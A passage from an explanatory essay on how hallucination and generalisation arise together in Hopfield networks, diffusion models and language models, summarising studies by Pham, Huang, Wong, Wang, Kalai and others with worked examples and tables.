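Spurious states were a nuisance because the network was meant only for recall. In 1983 Hopfield and two colleagues proposed a remedy called unlearning, which raises the energy of states the network falls into on its own. In the small example, this can be done by subtracting 0.3 from every connection, which amounts to storing the all-black picture with a negative weight. That picture becomes unstable, while A, B and C remain stable. According to Pham, unlearning takes a lot of computation in practice and doesn't remove the problem completely.

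Many examples in natural data resemble one another, unlike A, B and C. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) study networks that store many similar patterns. They form a representative pattern from the most common value at each position, and show that the storage rule can make this pattern more stable than any of the examples. They call such a stable state a prototype, after the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people learn categories.

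A large network that stores ten scans of the letter R, each with a different random tenth of its pixels wrong, recalls none of them and instead produces a clean R that was never stored. Any two scans agree in about 82 per cent of their pixels and differ in 18 per cent, so their overlap is 0.64N. When the network starts from one scan, that scan's value for each pixel gets a weight of 1 in the vote, and the value in each of the other nine gets a weight of 0.64. A pixel that is wrong only in the starting scan is therefore outvoted by about 5.8 to 1 and gets corrected.

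This is generalisation, and it comes from the same majority vote that produced the all-black picture. The majority is informative for the scans because they are noisy versions of one original, whereas A, B and C have no common original. This supports the first half of the identity claim. The second half has less support, because the two kinds of state differ inside the network. The all-black picture lies in a shallower valley than the pictures it came from, while the clean R lies in a deeper valley than its scans. McAlister and colleagues also cite Gorman and others, who found that prototypes differ from other spurious states in the ratio between the energies of their most and least stable units.

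These quantities measure how well the stored examples agree. If all ten scans came from a page where the R was missing its leg, the network would recall a P, and the valley would be just as deep. Under the definitions used here, that would be an error in the data rather than a hallucination.

The order in which patterns fail under damage also changes. Nearly all the scans support each unit of the clean R, so it can lose many more connections than a pattern that only one scan supports. Deleting connections at random would therefore harm the unusual details first and the shared shape last. Unlearning, however, does not protect the clean R. Like a useless blend, the clean R is a state that nobody stored and that the network falls into on its own, so a procedure that can't distinguish useful prototypes from useless blends will weaken both.

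Overloading can thus be productive if the data have structure. Krotov and colleagues say that a memory network that exceeds its capacity becomes a generative model, one that produces new examples. Pham describes recent work in which networks loaded with structured patterns formed attractors near examples from the same source that they had never stored, and could still recall the stored examples.

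### From copying to new images

Most image generators today are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes each image with random noise, from a little to enough to hide the image completely, and the network learns to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between the real and predicted noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it over many small steps.

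Predicting noise is closely related to moving downhill on an energy landscape. If likely images have low energy, moving a noisy image in the direction in which energy falls fastest makes it more plausible. Researchers call the direction and steepness of this fall the score. The predicted noise is the score multiplied by a known factor.

A perfect network would be useless as a generator. If it predicted the noise as well as the training images allow, its energy at noise variance v would be

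E(x) = −2v log Σₘ exp(−‖x − pᵐ‖²/2v)

where the pᵐ are the training images. This is also the energy of a dense associative memory, a modern relative of the Hopfield network with a much larger capacity. With two training images, the landscape has a single valley halfway between them as long as the standard deviation of the noise is at least half the distance between the images. With less noise the valley splits in two, and as the noise disappears, each half moves to one of the training images. A perfect network would therefore only ever return copies. New images, good or bad, exist because real networks fail to fit this landscape exactly.

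Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied how this failure develops as the training set grows. They used four image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and churches (LSUN-Church). For each collection, they trained 38 models on training sets ranging from two images to the whole collection. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had been trained on.

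They sorted the generated images by looking for near-duplicates. An image counted as memorised if it closely matched a training image. It counted as spurious if it matched another generated image but no training image, since generating the same new image repeatedly suggests an attractor. It counted as generalised if it matched neither.

| Collection | Images available | Copying starts to fall at | Copying levels off at |
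|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| LSUN-Church | 126,227 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

With small training sets, the models mostly produced copies. As the sets grew, copying declined, and spurious images became more common and then rarer as generalised images took over. Larger networks needed bigger training sets to make this change, as one would expect if they can memorise more.

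Pham and colleagues also measured the size of each basin by finding the most noise they could add to a generated image and still have the model return to it. Memorised images had the largest basins on average, followed by spurious ones, while generalised images had almost none. The landscape also tended to be more sharply curved around memorised and spurious images than around generalised ones, though not at every training size. Generalised images seem to lie on a nearly flat valley floor, where the model can stop almost anywhere.

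In a toy version, the training data were points on a circle, so any new point on the circle was a correct answer. A model trained on two points returned those two. With nine points, it had new valleys that matched no training point, and with 1,000 it generated points all around the circle.

The sorting method is weakened by thresholds for near-duplicates that Pham and colleagues set partly by eye, and by its dependence on how many images they generated. When they generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, instead of four times, they found more spurious images around the peak. Some images had therefore counted as generalised only because the smaller sample did not include a near-duplicate of them. The overall pattern was the same with both sample sizes.

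A bigger problem for the question of hallucination is that the categories measure repetition, not whether an image is any good. One of the spurious images was a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in the training set had two sleeves or none. If the model had generated this shirt only once, it would have counted as generalised, while a good new shirt generated twice would have counted as spurious. The experiment provides good evidence that models copy less and generate more new images when trained on more data, but it can't show how many of those new images are correct.

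It also doesn't show that spurious states lead to generalisation. The 2025 paper called them the first signs of it. In the 2026 thesis, Pham still considers it plausible that they drive generalisation but says the work doesn't prove it. The peak could also be a side effect. As copying fades, some valleys may temporarily belong to several similar training images, even if the flat valley floor forms for other reasons. Testing this would require suppressing the spurious states during training and checking whether generalisation still appeared. Pham and colleagues also point out that spurious states need not be mixtures of stored images, so the Hopfield network's majority vote may not apply here.

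Pham's thesis adds a text experiment that does have correct answers. Models with about 24, 135 and 384 million weights learned to restore passages in which a program had replaced some words or word pieces with random ones. With little training data, they restored training passages well and unseen passages badly. As the data grew, they got worse at restoring training passages and better at restoring unseen ones, until they did equally well on both. Real passages that were not in the training set had thus become at least partial attractors. Generalisation and input robustness developed together here, because restoring an unseen passage requires both.

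Pham also measured the models' confidence using the entropy of each prediction, which is close to zero when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Entropy was close to zero for the pieces the model restored correctly and usually higher for those it didn't. This is evidence against the second half of the identity claim, but it isn't very strong, because a damaged sentence often has several reasonable repairs. A model that writes "big" where the original had "large" has failed to restore the word, even though it hasn't stated anything false.

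### Extra fingers and the gaps between kinds of image

Diffusion models are notorious for generating hands with six fingers. In 2024 Aithal and colleagues proposed mode interpolation as an explanation. Suppose the training data fall into separate clusters, or modes, with nothing in between. The true score changes abruptly halfway between two clusters, because images on either side of the midpoint should move in opposite directions. A network tends to learn a smoother version of this change, so it doesn't push some images firmly enough towards either cluster, and they end up in the gap.

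Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested this on single numbers instead of images. Their training data came from narrow peaks at 1, 1.5 and 2. When they penalised large weights during training, the learned score became smoother and the model generated more numbers between the peaks. Smaller training sets had the same effect. In Pham and colleagues' image models, very small training sets led to copying instead, so the effect of training size must depend on the network and the data. On photographs of hands, Bhosale and colleagues found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.44) between errors in the score and hallucinations.

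Some errors of this kind are unavoidable for a generator that turns noise into outputs by a continuous function. Let the noise be a random number z from a standard bell curve, and let the data form two clusters separated by a gap of width g. If the function f(z) reaches both clusters, it has to cross the gap somewhere, because a continuous function can't jump. If f changes by at most L for each unit of z, the crossing takes up a stretch of z at least g/L long. When each cluster accounts for about half of the outputs and the crossing is short, the probability of landing in the gap is at least roughly

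0.4 × g/L

With g = 1 and L = 100, that is about one output in 250.

A generator can avoid the gap by ignoring one cluster, or by choosing a cluster at random and using a separate function for each. The argument also assumes that the data fall into truly separate clusters, which is plausible for the number of fingers on a hand but less so for the colour of a wall. It implies a conflict between covering every cluster and never landing in a gap, but places no limit on correct new outputs within the clusters. A steeper function makes errors rarer and can still produce endless new examples from both clusters, so this conflict is not the one that the trade-off claim predicts between generalisation and hallucination.

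A second explanation of faulty images is a mechanism described by Kamb and Ganguli, which Pham summarises as patch mixing. The model makes new images by recombining local features from different training images. This would account for many good images, since a familiar door can fit a familiar wall in a new way. It could also produce a shirt with one sleeve or a hand with too many fingers, because each patch looks right next to its neighbours but the number of fingers is a property of the whole hand. If this explanation is correct, the same mechanism produces both good and bad combinations, and a network that also checked the whole image could in principle keep the good ones and reject the bad ones. Interpolation and patch mixing might both contribute to the same error.

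### What happens when the score is made sharper

If overly smooth scores cause hallucinations, making them sharper should help. Bhosale and colleagues support this with a formula for the model's density at a point x outside the data, at distance δ from the nearest region with plenty of data:

p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − ½Lδ²)

C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the score, and L measures how quickly the score can change from one point to the next. The right-hand side is always above zero, so the model always has some chance of generating an implausible image. This lower bound gets smaller as L increases, which allows the model to hallucinate less but doesn't guarantee that it will, so evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

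The method adds a penalty to the training loss that is large when the score changes too slowly. Calculating this exactly would take too long for images, so Bhosale and colleagues use an approximation based on how much uncertainty the network predicts for each pixel. The penalty is strongest in the last steps of noise removal, when hallucinations tend to appear. They also created two collections of test images, playing cards and chessboards, whose validity a program can check by fixed rules. The chess collection has at least 10⁴⁴ valid configurations, too many for a model to memorise. Hallucinations fell by up to about 25 per cent on the new collections and up to about 26 per cent on existing ones.

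Their definitions suit the trade-off claim better than those of Pham and colleagues. They first classify images as hallucinated if they lie where real data are practically absent. The rest count as memorised if they are close to a training image and as generalised if they aren't. Every image belongs to exactly one of these groups, so any drop in the share of hallucinated images must raise the share of memorised images, generalised images or both.

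In an imaginary model, 20 per cent of the output is hallucinated, 10 per cent is memorised and 70 per cent is generalised, meaning correct and new. A correction then cuts hallucinations by a quarter, or five percentage points. If copying rises by the same five points, to 15 per cent, the generalised share stays at 70 per cent. It would fall only if copying rose by more than that. Bhosale and colleagues summarise their results as fewer hallucinations with high fidelity and diversity. That is encouraging, but a model that copied more often from a varied training set could also score well on both, so these results don't establish how the generalised share changed.

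Bhosale and colleagues also tried an existing correction that steers the image towards a particular class at each step, and observed mode collapse, in which a model stops producing some of the kinds of image in its training data. Mode collapse is one of the ways to avoid the gap in the continuous-function argument. It reduces errors by losing some correct outputs, as the trade-off claim would predict, but one method with this effect doesn't show that every method must have it.

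Remedies for copying and hallucination can also conflict. Pham's thesis suggests reducing memorisation by penalising sharp curvature in the energy landscape around generated images, whereas Bhosale and colleagues' penalty encourages sharper curvature to reduce hallucination. Applied equally everywhere, the two would work against each other, and a model that copied less could generate more six-fingered hands. The curvature should instead depend on direction. The landscape should rise steeply between a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered one, and stay flat between two hands that differ only in pose. A network with both properties would hallucinate little and still produce many correct new images. However, the training data don't label these directions, and Bhosale and colleagues' method sharpens the score globally because nobody knows in advance where the edges of the data lie.

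## Language models that infer a fact and invent one by the same route

The 1981 gang network filled in "burglar" for both Lance and Lenny, which was correct only for Lance. Huang and colleagues set up much the same situation in modern language models. They trained each model on a few facts about invented people, then asked it for a fact the training text had left out.

### Raul's French and Raul's Java

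Suppose a model learns from its training text that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. When asked what Raul speaks, it answers French, although the text never mentioned his language. If the text says instead that Alice codes in Java, the model concludes that Raul does too. Huang and colleagues argue that both answers come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from training facts that don't appear in the prompt. They count French as generalisation and Java as hallucination, because living in Paris is a reason to speak French but not to code in Java.

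The researchers fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of new text. Each run used 100 invented names and five pairs, such as five cities and their languages, with 20 people assigned to each pair. In that example, the text gave the city of all 100 people but the language of only 20, four for each city. The models then had to supply the language of the other 80.

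One set of pairs correctly matched cities with the languages spoken there. A second set shuffled the languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin and people in Berlin spoke French. The other three sets arbitrarily linked country of birth to programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to taste in music.

The measure is the mean rank of the expected answer. A model assigns a probability to each of ten candidates (the five cities and the five languages, for example), and the rank is the number of candidates with a higher probability than the expected answer, so a perfect score is 0. When the answer is a language, a model that ranked the five languages first but in random order would average 2, and one that ranked all ten candidates in random order would average 4.5.

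| Model | City and language, true | City and language, shuffled | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

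All five models extended the true pairing almost perfectly. In 17 of the 20 arbitrary cases, they also did better than random guessing among answers of the right kind, though sometimes only narrowly. Four examples per pair were enough.

These figures measure how strongly the models can make arbitrary inferences, not how often they would in ordinary use. The results were sensitive to the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and set of pairs and reported the one with the best test rank. For the arbitrary pairs, this was the learning rate that made the model follow the rule most closely.

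They repeated the test with 500 real people from a public set of quiz questions, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports and giving the sport for half of the people. A blind choice among the sports would average 4.5. Gemma reached 0.68, Mistral 1.36, OLMo 1.41 and Qwen 3.30. (Llama's 2.29 comes with a standard error of 4.26, which three runs with that average can't produce, since ranks are never negative. It is probably a misprint.)

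*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) gave earlier evidence of such links in language models. It looked for a linear formula that converts a model's scores for possible cities into its scores for possible countries. Huang and colleagues cite this work as a sign that one kind of link can produce both good and bad inferences, and add that the two linked facts need not be causally related.

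### Why two matrices fill a gap that one leaves empty

To find out where the inference comes from, Huang and colleagues shrank the task until they could analyse it mathematically. They used a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a step called attention combines information from different tokens. This one had a single attention layer and nothing else. Its input was a person s and a relation r, such as "speaks". If attention gives the person and the relation equal weight, the score for an answer a is

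score(a) = M(a, s) + M(a, r)

where M is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person or relation. In a real transformer, M is the product of two matrices. The value matrix extracts information from each token, and the output matrix turns this information into scores. Theorists often merge the two and train M directly. That looks harmless, because with enough internal dimensions both versions can represent exactly the same tables.

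Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 20 pairs of facts, with four people for each pair. The training data gave the second fact for only one of the four. Both versions learned this data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices also got the withheld facts right. The merged one had zeros in the part of the table where those facts belonged, so it could only guess.

The difference arises during training. Many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards the smallest one that keeps each right answer a fixed margin ahead of the wrong ones. The measure of size depends on the version. When the program trains M directly, size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is smallest when the cells that the training data don't constrain are zero. When the program trains two separate matrices, it keeps their squared entries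 small, which amounts to keeping the nuclear norm of M small.

Any table is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. If the patterns are at right angles to each other, their sizes are called singular values, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The effect already shows in a table with four cells:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
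| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For a table of this size, the squares of the two singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x², and their product is the size of the determinant, |x − 1|. Therefore

(nuclear norm)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

| Value of x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

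The Frobenius norm is smallest when the cell is empty, but the nuclear norm is smallest when it holds a 1. A 1 makes Alice's and Raul's rows identical, so a single pattern covers the whole table. Leaving the cell empty requires a second pattern to cancel the first in that cell, which adds more to the nuclear norm than it removes.

The full problem fixes only the margins between answers, so the network may fill the gap less firmly. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the version with separate matrices, the expected answer for a withheld fact beats every other answer by at least

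√(m_train/m_test), or 1 if that is smaller

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per pair with and without the second fact in the training data. The margin on the training examples themselves is at least 1. With four and 16 people, as in the experiment on the large models, the guaranteed margin is 0.5. With one person and 100 it is still 0.1. In the merged version, the expected answer has no lead at all over the other languages, whatever the numbers.

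Three internal dimensions were enough to solve a case with three pairs, and the solution can be drawn as a map. People lie on a flat plane, grouped by city. "Lives in" is an arrow pointing up from the plane, and "speaks" is an arrow pointing down. Each group has its city above it and the matching language below it. Raul's city puts him in the Paris group, so following the "speaks" arrow from his position leads to French.

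Renaming French as Java would not change any number in this network. Both halves of the identity claim hold for it, because the same process gives both answers and nothing inside the network distinguishes a true pairing from an arbitrary one. Merging the matrices removes both inferences together, as the common-cause claim also predicts. The network is not opaque, since anyone can read the inference off the map.

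Separate matrices don't make every inference possible, however. Language models that learn "A is B" often can't infer "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer of the same kind and proves that a simple addition to the training data can help it reverse a fact. The inferences a network makes therefore also depend on how its training text presents the facts.

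It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. The result for separate matrices assumes fixed attention, and Huang and colleagues left learned attention to future work. Large models also have dozens of layers and start fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge. As Huang and colleagues suggest, the models probably did better on the true pairing than on the arbitrary ones because they already associated Paris with French. In a large model, then, both earlier training and fine-tuning support the inference that Raul speaks French, while only fine-tuning supports the inference that he uses Java.

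### Cheese, siblings and the blank part of the table

Wong applies the idea of filling in a mostly blank table to whole sentences. For three-word sentences, the table becomes a cube-shaped array, called a tensor, with one cell for each possible sentence. Training teaches a model which words follow the word pairs in its data, but doesn't constrain what it puts after any other pair.

A model that has learned "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese" may also complete "mouse eat" with "cheese". The result is ungrammatical, but it will satisfy a user who has already typed "mouse eat". If the training data list Jack and Jill as siblings, and Jane and John as siblings, the model may combine familiar words in the same way and state with great confidence that Jack and John are siblings, even though they are father and son.

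Wong's explanation is close to that of Huang and colleagues, but it relies on a table's rank, the number of simple patterns needed to build it, rather than its nuclear norm, the total size of those patterns. In the sibling example, with Jack and Jane as rows and Jill and John as columns, the data put 1s in two opposite corners of the table. Filling the empty corners with 1s rather than 0s cuts the rank from 2 to 1 but leaves the nuclear norm at 2. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore doesn't explain this error, but a shortage of internal dimensions could. The data also support this inference less than the one about Raul, because Raul and Alice share a city, while Jack and Jane share only the fact that each has a sibling.

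To see how common such completions are, Wong trained a tiny transformer on 400 sets of random triples and counted the triples that were not in the data but whose last token got a probability of at least 95 per cent. There were 5 to 20 times as many of these as training triples. Wong also trained 165 models of different sizes on a single set of 29 triples. The smaller models generally produced a larger number of confident new triples, which would be expected if a lack of space forces a network to reuse patterns. But even the larger models produced more than ten times as many new triples as there were in the training set, so a lack of space can't be the whole cause.

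Because the triples were random, the blanks had no correct answers. The counts show how readily a small transformer confidently fills in blanks, but they don't measure what share of its answers would be true in a world with regularities. Nobody can repeat the count on a large model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible pairs of opening tokens, and real prompts are much longer than two tokens.

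Wong concludes that a model cannot tell good completions from bad ones, and that only contradicting data, such as a sentence making Jack and John friends, can rule a completion out. One proposed remedy is to add a special "unsupported" token and train the model to produce it after a sample of word pairs missing from the data. Wong did not test this and warns that it could also suppress useful completions.

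### Is it a mistake to follow the rule?

The arbitrary rules in Huang and colleagues' data had no exceptions. If the text gives the programming language of four people born in Brazil and all four use Assembly, then guessing Assembly for a fifth is ordinary induction. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the fifth uses Assembly at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 per cent, assuming that every rate of Assembly use was equally likely before the first example. The test also scores Assembly as correct, so the guess is both supported and true, and it seems wrong to call it a hallucination.

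Causation doesn't separate inferring a fact from inventing one either. A falling barometer doesn't cause rain, but it is a good reason to take an umbrella. And living in Paris doesn't guarantee that someone speaks French.

A person's background knowledge might make the answer unreasonable after all. Most people know that programmers in every country use many languages, and would suspect that four matching cases were a coincidence or a quirk of the sample. A language model's training text contains the same background knowledge. This also makes the shuffled cities the clearest case of hallucination, because all the text from before fine-tuning suggests that a person in Paris speaks French, and only four invented people suggest Mandarin. Qwen and Mistral followed the shuffled rule no better than chance, while Gemma followed it almost perfectly.

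Out-of-context reasoning can also extend far beyond one missing fact. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it were living in that century. This is quite a good guess about what sort of text contains such names, but if the model then describes the telegraph as a recent invention, the statement is false.

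The experiments by Huang and colleagues are good evidence that one mechanism extends both sensible and arbitrary rules. They are weaker evidence about hallucination, because everyone in their data followed the rules, so Raul could not be compared with a Parisian who didn't speak French.

### Adding people who break the rule

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, did include exceptions in the data. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to attributes. An attribute matched the person's surname with probability ρ and was otherwise chosen at random. At ρ = 0.9, nearly one person in ten broke the rule. Half of the people appeared in the training text, and the rest were available for testing.

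Wang and colleagues then tried several ways of detecting invented answers, some based on the model's confidence and another on a signal in its internal activity. Several worked well when surnames carried no information, but most did badly at ρ = 0.9. The team also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the link between surname and attribute got stronger, the models declined to answer less often and recalled fewer of the facts they had been trained on. Models with 1 billion weights were no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

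A theorem in the same paper about kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from its similarity to the training points, helps to explain this. The theorem assumes that 99 per cent of the labels agree in one part of the space and that labels are random elsewhere. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, a predictor that fits every training point and still generalises will be confident about new points in the regular part and unconfident about those in the random part. No fixed confidence threshold can therefore identify new points in the regular part as unfamiliar. If each training point influences only its immediate surroundings, detecting unfamiliar points becomes trivial because the predictor is confident only about what it has memorised, but it no longer generalises.

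That is a trade-off, although the confidence itself isn't a fault. Where 99 per cent of the labels agree, a predictor should be about 99 per cent confident. It will be wrong about the remaining 1 per cent, and no method could do better if nothing in the input distinguishes those cases. But Wang and colleagues' language models lost the distinction between remembering a person and guessing from the surname, and that distinction is worth keeping even when the guesses are usually right.

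Contradicting data can therefore separate the true inferences from the false ones only if the exceptions have something in common. If everyone who broke the surname rule had gone to the same university, a model could learn to use the rule for everybody else. If the exceptions are scattered at random, adding more of them will lower the model's confidence in both true and false answers. Wong's contradicting sentences block only the completions they mention and perhaps some similar ones. Theorists have studied more generally what a learner can achieve with and without such negative examples.

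Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using factual quiz questions. They couldn't control the training data, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and consistent when these things appeared together more often, even if the answer was wrong. On the two open models, most methods for detecting hallucinations were barely better than chance when the question and answer were most closely associated. These results fit the surname experiment, but they show only a correlation, and questions closely associated with their answers may differ from other questions in other ways.

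There is better evidence that engineers can separate learning from a different kind of error. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong and the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. While it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell about 15 percentage points from its peak of 93 per cent. When they left out the new facts, there was no such fall.

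The cause seems to be overlap, as it was in the networks of the 1980s. After the model learned that an invented place called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Invented places with random codes for names caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues then used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the loss of accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

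For this type of error, the trade-off between learning and hallucinating has almost disappeared. But Kaplan and colleagues chose isolated new facts, such as the capital of a state, so that learning one would be unlikely to help with another. Learning them is memorisation rather than generalisation. Researchers could now repeat the experiment by Huang and colleagues with self-distillation added. The earlier copy of the model already predicts that a Parisian speaks French and has no basis for predicting Java, so the penalty might preserve the French inference and weaken the Java one. It might also weaken every new inference, including the true ones.

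### Right kind of answer, wrong country

Some errors come from the prompt rather than the training data. Given the start of the sentence "The original language of *A Secret* was", Llama-3 continues with "French". If a sentence about the Honda Civic comes first, the model continues with "Japanese". In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied 106 million combinations of a question and an irrelevant sentence. The extra sentence lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 only from 47.2 to 43.1 per cent, but changed 38.3 per cent of its answers.

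The changed answers followed a pattern. Cheng and colleagues checked 500 candidate answers that ranked among a model's top three only after they had added the irrelevant sentence. Of these, 84.4 per cent were of the right class (a language, when the question asked for one), 81.6 per cent reflected something in the added sentence, and 71.0 per cent did both. The way they selected the candidates partly explains the 81.6 per cent, but not the 84.4 per cent. They call this class-based generalisation. The model infers what kind of thing the answer should be and combines it with a detail from the prompt, which sometimes produces a correct answer.

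Cheng and colleagues also followed this process inside the network. When they converted each layer's activity into words, the word "languages" appeared first and particular languages appeared in later layers. The question and the irrelevant sentence influenced the answer through different pathways, which competed mainly between layers 17 and 24. In 1,000 cases where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer, they blocked attention to that sentence at those two layers. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 of these cases.

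This is evidence against the first half of the identity claim, at least for errors of this kind. "French" and "Japanese" share the step that selects a language, but the detail that completes them arrives by separate routes, and an experimenter can weaken one. The result doesn't settle the common-cause claim. In ordinary use, the previous sentence is usually relevant, and a model needs the pathway from it to answer correctly. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the same blocking affects such answers. The irrelevant sentence determined about 24 per cent of answers in the 70-billion-weight Llama-3, compared with 25 per cent in the smaller one, so the larger model did little better.

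### Model size and the sum of 5 and 7

If limited capacity makes a network fill in missing information, as Wong's counts suggest, a small network might also be better at finding rules. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers to add and subtract single digits. They withheld the four problems that combined 5 and 7 from training, then tested each one ten times. In a separate experiment, they trained the networks to recite 50 capital cities.

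| Weights, arithmetic version | Withheld sums correct | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest network lacked the capacity to memorise the capitals but solved 5 + 7, while the larger ones memorised them but failed to solve the sum. When Barron and White trained the networks on both tasks together, none solved the withheld sums.

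The larger networks made fewer correct inferences but did not give fewer false answers. They got all 40 attempts at the withheld sums wrong. Wong suggests that a network which memorises more will produce fewer confident inventions. That may be right, but a network that has memorised its training data and cannot decline to answer must still produce something when given a new question.

Barron and White are cautious about the small network's success. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits, it got no additions right and fewer than 5 per cent of subtractions, so it hadn't learned to add in general. The result also depends on a single withheld pair of digits. The largest network's learning rate was a thousand times lower than the others', but this can't explain the contrast among the three smaller networks, which shared the same settings. Training the largest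 network for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 didn't help.

The pattern can't be a general law about size. The models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned have at least 600 times as many weights as Barron and White's largest network, and they had more than enough room to memorise 120 short facts. They still extended the link between city and language to 80 new people from 20 examples. A shortage of room can make a network generalise, but the preference for a small nuclear norm does so even when there is room to spare, and knowledge from earlier training also helps.

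## Birthdays seen once: a lower bound on false answers

The models that guessed Raul's language had other Parisians to go by, but other people's birthdays don't help a model work out someone's birthday, so generalisation can't supply a date that the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues used facts of this kind to prove a lower limit on false answers. The limit applies to a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. It holds for any kind of network because the proof uses only the data and the model's output probabilities.

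### From producing statements to judging them

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only recites an error-free training text. But pretraining favours neither, since it pushes the model's probabilities towards those of the source of the training text, including parts of the source that the model never saw. To find out how many errors this causes, Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

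All plausible statements fall into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. An examiner tosses a coin. On heads, he takes a statement from the real text, which is assumed to contain no errors. On tails, he picks a statement from E, each with equal probability. A judge then decides whether the statement is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

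The judge accepts an error only if the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The examiner picks each error with probability 1/(2|E|). So the model writes such errors at least twice as often as the judge accepts them.

The judge can also reject a valid statement. Let B be the set of all statements it rejects, and p(B) the share of the real text that lies in B. Valid statements come up in half of the tosses, so this mistake has probability p(B)/2. Now assume that the model gives B roughly the same total probability as the real text does. Valid statements can use up very little of it, because there are at most |V| of them in B and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives

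error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's rate of mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the model's total probability for B and the real text's.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the real text always gives a date, and the model has never seen this person's. The model then matches the text best by giving each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong whenever it is shown the real one, which is half the time. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

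### Counting the people who appear once

Language models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong. Their overall error rate on birthdays depends on how many questions are about people missing from their training text. Nobody can count those people, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how often they would come up. If we take one birthday statement out of the text, the person it describes is missing from the rest only if they appeared exactly once. The share of statements about people who appear once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often one more statement from the same source would be about somebody new.

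The singleton rate is the share of statements in a text that are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Suppose a text gives the birthdays of 10,000 people, 2,000 of them once and the other 8,000 six times each. It then contains 50,000 statements, and the singleton rate is 2,000/50,000, or 4 per cent. If the text contained only 10,000 statements, 2,000 of them about people it mentions nowhere else, the rate would be 20 per cent. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a fifth of birthday facts appear once and the model gets at least a fifth of them wrong. This works only if one counts statements rather than people.

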